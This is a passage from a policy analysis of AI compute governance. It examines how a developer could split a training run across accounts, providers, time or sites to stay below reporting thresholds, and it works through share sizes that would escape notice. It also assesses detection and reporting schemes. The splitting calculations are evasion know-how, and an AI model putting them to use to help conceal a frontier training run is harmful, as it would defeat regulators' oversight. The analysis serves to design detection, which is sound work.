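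More detailed readings can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. In other work, researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. One power reading per second contains far less information than the data used in those studies. A probe that takes ten million readings per second deserves more caution, but it may not need to be so fast, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95% accurate when they kept only one reading in 256.

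The least intrusive design would leave the readings with the provider, whose software would classify the work and keep only the result, such as "probably training, 4,096 chips, 54 days". The provider would contact the government only if it had reason to suspect a violation, as Heim and colleagues proposed. Since the June classifier needs less than a minute of data at a time, the provider could delete most readings almost at once, but it would have to keep any that triggered an alarm until the customer had a chance to challenge the alarm.

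This protects customers from the government more than from the provider. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models themselves and also rent chips to other developers, so their customers may worry most about the provider's own AI teams. The provider would have to keep those teams from seeing the readings, and an outside auditor would have to check that it did. Confidential computing might eventually replace detailed readings, but Ansari reports that the versions available on AI chips in April 2026 did not support work spread over several GPUs, so they could not be used for the large jobs that matter most here.

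## Splitting usage to stay below a threshold

A provider that first screens customers by size will overlook a developer whose usage at that provider looks small. A developer could deliberately avoid notice by splitting its work into parts that each stay below the threshold. This is called structuring, a term from banking.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day. According to Egan and Heim, some customers responded by spreading their transactions over several accounts or days. Someone with $27,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on each of three days without triggering a report. Congress made it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report, even if the money was earned legally.

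Computing is harder to split than cash. Three deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $27,000, but the parts of a training run are useful only if the developer can combine them into one model. Each part has to continue from an earlier part's results or exchange results with parts running at the same time.

### Structuring and ordinary use of several clouds

Honest developers also divide their work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent from several providers. A developer may do this because no single provider has enough free chips, prices differ, or it doesn't want to depend on one supplier. Limited electricity is another reason. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres.

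Suppose two developers each rent 24,000 chips from each of four providers, one because it couldn't find 96,000 at a single provider and the other to avoid a report. Their bills could be identical. To establish the second developer's purpose, an investigator would need internal messages, a witness, or a pattern with no commercial explanation, such as four orders that all fall just below the threshold.

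A developer's reason for splitting its work among clouds matters less if the law puts the duty on the developer. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the total computing for a model, so the split doesn't change the developer's obligations. A developer that rents from four clouds has to add up all four rentals. If it leaves some out, it breaks the law whatever its reason for using four clouds, and the split only makes the omission harder to discover.

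If the law puts the duty on the provider, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer can prevent the duty from arising by splitting its usage.

### What a developer can divide

| What the developer divides | Counting rule that answers it | Main cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at one provider | Add up all accounts with the same owner | Ownership checks on every large customer |
| Time | Keep a running total | Long-standing customers build up large totals without training a large model |
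| Sites of one provider | Add up linked sites | Unrelated jobs look like one large job |
| Providers | Have providers share reports | Competitors or officials learn about customers' plans |
| Stages of a model's development | Count by model | Officials depend on the developer to say which jobs belong to the model |

Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for customers who pose as several people, because customers can do this to get around a provider's terms. Providers could extend these checks to companies by adding up the usage of all accounts with the same owner. This fails if the developer has hidden its ownership behind an intermediary.

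The cash rule's total resets every day, but a training run can last for months, so a total for computing has to cover a longer period. If it never resets, almost every customer who stays will eventually cross the threshold. At 40% utilisation, a company with 4,096 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in just under two years, even if it only ran a chatbot. If the provider counted only the last 18 months, a customer would need about 5,300 H100s at the same utilisation to reach 10^26. The chatbot company would then stay below the threshold, but so could a developer who spread a training run over a longer period.

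Heim and colleagues consider splitting usage among one provider's data centres relatively easy to detect, because the provider has the records for all of them. The US rule of November 2026 already counts linked data centres together. Combining sites disadvantages customers who run separate jobs at several of them, because the total is a poor measure of any one job's size.

A developer might split the stages of a model's development across providers, pretraining it on one cloud, improving it with reinforcement learning on a second, and generating training data on a third. It might also take over a partly trained model from another company. The European Commission's counting method covers these cases, but a provider's records don't show which jobs belonged to which model, so officials would have to rely on the developer's logs. A company that takes over a model may not know how much computing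 the previous developer used.

### A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and keep every provider's count below 10^26. Three equal shares would come to exactly 10^26 each, so it needs at least four. Each of four equal shares is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer wants to finish in 90 days and achieves 40% utilisation on H100s, the number of chips in each share is:

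**7.5 × 10^25 ÷ (7,776,000 seconds × 989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 24,400**

Each share would therefore be nearly six times as large as the 4,096-chip rental. Each share would fill about 3,050 servers and cost $105 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would draw between 27 and 46 megawatts at the earlier ratios of power to chips. Its aggregate TPP would be about 386 million, 32 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

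Any provider would notice renting out that much computing. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that customers who want thousands of chips have to request them in advance. Splitting the run would keep each share below the reporting threshold, but each of the four providers would still have a customer large enough to ask questions about.

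The warnings Egan and Heim proposed at 50% and 80% of the threshold would only partly work. A provider that guessed the utilisation correctly would issue the first warning on day 60 but never the second, because the share ends at 75% of the threshold. A cautious provider that assumed peak speed would conclude on day 48 that the customer had crossed 10^26. To stay below the threshold by that estimate, the developer would need eight shares instead of four, each still using about 12,200 H100s. Overestimating utilisation therefore makes splitting harder but also causes more false warnings.

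### When a share stops being conspicuous

A developer can make each share smaller by using more shares or taking longer. The table gives the number of H100s in each share of the same 3 × 10^26 run, at 40% utilisation, if all the shares run at the same time. It assumes that splitting does not reduce efficiency, which favours the developer.

| Shares | 90 days | One year | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
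| 4 | 24,400 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 12 | 8,100 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 600 | 400 |
| 100 | 970 | 240 | 160 |

If a developer split its computing equally among 40 providers for a year, each provider would have a customer renting about 600 H100s, fewer than the 758 at which the November 2026 rule begins, and paying about $10.5 million. A fairly small provider could supply that many, and such a customer would not stand out. The hard part for the developer would be arranging 40 rentals without anybody connecting them, and making them work together for a year.

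Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers would find it hard to stay below a threshold by splitting their usage among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, a developer of the next generation would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it, and the generation after that would need many more. They thought it would be very hard to find that many providers with enough capacity, and harder still to do so unnoticed.

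This argument is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 11 shares. It is much weaker for a model slightly above the threshold, since a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two. Even the four shares in the example would require no more providers than large developers use for ordinary reasons. The argument also assumes that each share goes to a different provider, but a developer could rent several shares from the same provider through companies that seem unrelated.

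How much a customer stands out also depends on the market. In early 2024, 24,400 H100s would have been a leading developer's whole training cluster. By the end of 2025, they equaled about 1.4% of OpenAI's estimated capacity, according to Epoch AI. As more customers rent on this scale, each will attract less attention.

A developer willing to wait may not need to split its usage. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. The leading developers would presumably have advanced further by then, so a regulator may be able to impose only a delay.

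### A proposed method of detection

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, make the most detailed case that officials could detect structuring. They consider work divided over time, work divided among accounts or providers that run in parallel, and training that the developer disguises as something else. Their method rests on five assumptions:

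- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record the operations, network use and internet traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers can identify their customers.
- Providers report large jobs, and who runs them, to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, the method only has to slow secret training down, not make it impossible. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if avoiding detection took three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

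In the first of the method's two steps, the provider sorts jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise it checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the network between servers. If all three exceed their limits, the provider classifies the job as training. If only one or two do, it classifies the job as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations where the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the provider doesn't miss small pieces of a larger run.

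In the second step, someone with access to all the reports adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. They add jobs that ran one after another, then jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combinations of the two. The customer faces an inspection if the total passes the legal threshold, or if its average computing speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

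That speed limit makes it much harder to avoid inspection by splitting usage. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, which about 1,070 H100s could reach at peak. Each of the four shares in the example has almost 23 times as many chips, so officials would inspect every share without having to add them together. To stay under the speed limit and still finish in 18 months, the developer would need about 15 shares.

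### How strong the case is

Seferis and Fist reason through scenarios and have not tested the method on data. They acknowledge that the public records of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. As written, the method also examines every possible combination of a customer's jobs, and 40 jobs have more than a trillion combinations. A provider could avoid this by keeping a running total, since adding a job never lowers the total.

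The low limits would lead to many inspections. A customer could pass 10^24 operations, counted at peak speed, with 130 H100s in 90 days, and a fast network alone would be enough for a job to count as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather have some needless inspections than miss a dangerous run, and they expect few companies to be large enough to matter. But far more companies can afford 1,070 H100s than can afford to train a frontier model, so officials would need a way to choose which ones to inspect.

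They also argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and can't reduce the computing it needs. This is true of total operations, which the provider can estimate from the bill, but less certain for network use, because newer training methods need much less communication. A job using these methods would still exceed the limit on operations, so the provider would not classify it as harmless. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training from the provider. That seems too strong for very large shares, since their size alone would lead to an inspection, but disguised training is a serious problem for small ones.

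The assumption about the number of providers is the weakest, because a developer who splits a frontier run needs only companies that can host one share of it. Fewer than ten companies may be able to host the whole run, but many more can host a share, and their number grows as the shares get smaller.

The method also adds up jobs separately for each customer, so if 15 companies with no visible connection each rented one share, nobody would combine their totals. The method therefore depends on finding out who owns the customers.

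### Training with less communication

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their results after every step. This used to be too slow over long distances, so splitting training among distant providers was impractical.

Kryś and colleagues give the example of a training run in which each step takes 4 seconds and combining the results over the public internet takes 60. If the groups combined their results after every step, the chips would work only 6.25% of the time. If they did so once every 500 steps, the chips would work 97% of the time, but the groups' copies of the model would drift apart in between. DiLoCo (Distributed Low Communication) addresses this by using two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. One updates each local copy at every step, and the other merges the copies' changes at long intervals.

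The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, on groups of chips on different continents. The groups synchronised every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues conclude that such methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a lot of traffic. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 2 terabytes. If each of the four shares sent out a full copy every 38 minutes, each would send about 3,400 copies, or 6.8 petabytes, in 90 days. The provider would certainly have a record of that, but a popular online service can also send out a lot of data, so the volume alone would prove little. Heavy traffic between a customer's servers and the same few addresses at rival clouds would be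 more suspicious.

Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to form a regular pattern. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably obscure this pattern, and that detection will be difficult unless providers compare their records. Neither group has tested this on a large run. Both regard shared information as essential, but Kryś and colleagues doubt that governments and providers are setting up the necessary checks quickly enough.

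Some models consist of many "experts", sub-models that each handle part of the input. Seferis and Fist concede that if developers could train these almost independently and join them at the end, there would be hardly any traffic to detect. Researchers have reported doing this with small models. If it also worked for frontier models, with the training split into small shares, Seferis and Fist think officials might need chips that can attest to the work they have done.

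#### How far the technique has come

The experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss used models of up to a billion parameters and 32 H100s. INTELLECT-1 was ten times larger, but training a dense model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/5,000 of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the example.

OpenAI and Google trained much larger models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across several sites, but they haven't said how far apart the sites were. A large cloud company can connect its own data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables, but a developer trying to hide a split among rival clouds would probably have to use ordinary connections.

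These examples date from July 2025 or earlier, and the record for a model trained over distant sites may well be higher by late 2026. Prime Intellect was aiming for models on the level of OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. The early models performed worse than others of similar size, but one set of experiments found that DiLoCo works better as models grow and can sometimes outperform ordinary training.

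Money was also a limit. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had together raised about $145 million. The example run would cost about $421 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Reinforcement learning is easier to split across providers. Kryś and colleagues write that a model may process text a thousand times for each update of its weights. The chips that generate rollouts need to send back only the text and its scores, so they don't need a fast connection. A developer could therefore rent most of the chips for this stage from many small providers, each of which would see what looked like inference. Counting computing by model would still include this work.

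#### Runs without an owner

Kryś and colleagues separate "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which volunteers or paying members contribute chips and nobody is in charge. A company that splits a run to avoid a threshold is doing distributed training. Someone pays for all the parts of the run, so adding up the computing by owner could in principle work.

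In a fully decentralised training run, the contributors really are separate customers, so adding up computing by owner would give many small, accurate totals. Only adding it up by model would show the size of the run, and the law would have to say who must report it. No training system was fully decentralised in mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for that.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, gives an idea of the possible scale. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and passed 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about three years and two months, even if every operation were useful for training. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's work and training are too different to compare directly, and training would probably take much longer.

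### What providers would have to share

If providers report only customers who cross the threshold, a split run produces no reports to add up, so providers have to start reporting at a lower level. The table shows what different levels would mean for the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, again at 40% utilisation.

| Providers report customers above | Fewest shares that avoid every report | Largest unreported share over 90 days |
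|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 32,500 H100s |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 16,200 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP | 31 | 3,250 H100s |
| 10^24 FLOP | 301 | 325 H100s |

The lowest level would make splitting almost impossible, but providers would have to report anyone who used 325 H100s for three months. A level of 10^25 looks like a reasonable compromise for a threshold of 10^26. A developer would need 31 separate rentals to stay below that level, while a customer like the one with 4,096 chips for 60 days would usually not reach it.

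Reports would also have to arrive during the run. Each of the four shares would pass 10^25 on day 12, and their total would pass 10^26 on day 30. An official could discover the split about two months before training ended if reports were monthly, but if they were yearly, the model might already be in use by the time the report arrived.

Each report could be short and omit code, training data and prices. It would need the customer's ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, the dates, the estimated operations and the utilisation the provider assumed, so that officials could put all the figures on the same basis before adding them up. It would also help to know whether the customer's servers exchanged large amounts of data with another cloud. If a reseller is involved, the reports would also need reservation identifiers so that nobody counted the same chips twice.

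Providers could exchange this information directly or send it to a central body. Private set intersection, which shows two providers which customers they have in common, has limited use here. Ten providers would need 45 comparisons to cover every pair, and would find that most large developers use several clouds, which is already known. They would still have to add up each customer's usage. A customer that used a different subsidiary at each provider would not produce a match unless the providers compared ultimate parent companies.

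Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. This would protect small customers but not large ones. Only a handful of companies rent 24,400 chips at once, and a competitor could probably guess which of them had just placed such an order.

#### Competition and privacy law

Companies that share customer lists and order sizes could use them to avoid competing for each other's customers, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. The precedent Egan and Heim cite, cyber threat sharing, offers limited reassurance because a cyber threat report is mainly about an attacker, while a report on a large rental is about a competitor's legitimate business. Providers would want more than this precedent before taking part, and Egan and Heim also suggest a law to protect them.

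Reporting only to a central body would remove most of this risk. The body could tell a provider only that a customer needed a closer look. Even that would reveal that the customer was also renting from another provider, so it might be better for the body to contact the customer directly.

Privacy law matters more for the names of directors and owners, who are individuals, than for the amount of computing. Heim and colleagues warn that providers that remove names from these records must do so well enough to satisfy the EU's data protection law. Sending the records abroad is also a problem, because the EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Governments could reduce this problem by collecting reports from providers in their own countries and exchanging only the totals for companies close to the threshold.

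Seferis and Fist think that sharing usage data is technically easy and that the main obstacle is getting the United States, the EU and China to agree. Without an agreement, a developer could run part of its computing in a country that does not take part, and the other countries' totals would be too low.

#### The example of banking

Banks faced the same problem, since no bank can see all of a customer's deposits at other banks. The US relies heavily on having banks report to a central collector, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit. Egan and Heim put its 2024 budget at $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. Similar units in other countries exchange information through the Egmont Group, which has 166 members.

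A body for computing could be far smaller, because it would deal with a few providers and perhaps a few hundred customers. Judging by the banking model, governments can also begin with national collectors and connect them later, without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

FinCEN has had trouble with shell companies, which criminals use to hide who is behind a transaction. A central body that collected reports on computing would have the same problem. It could immediately add up reports that named the same developer, but if the developer used four shell companies, it could not combine the reports about them until somebody found out who owned the companies.
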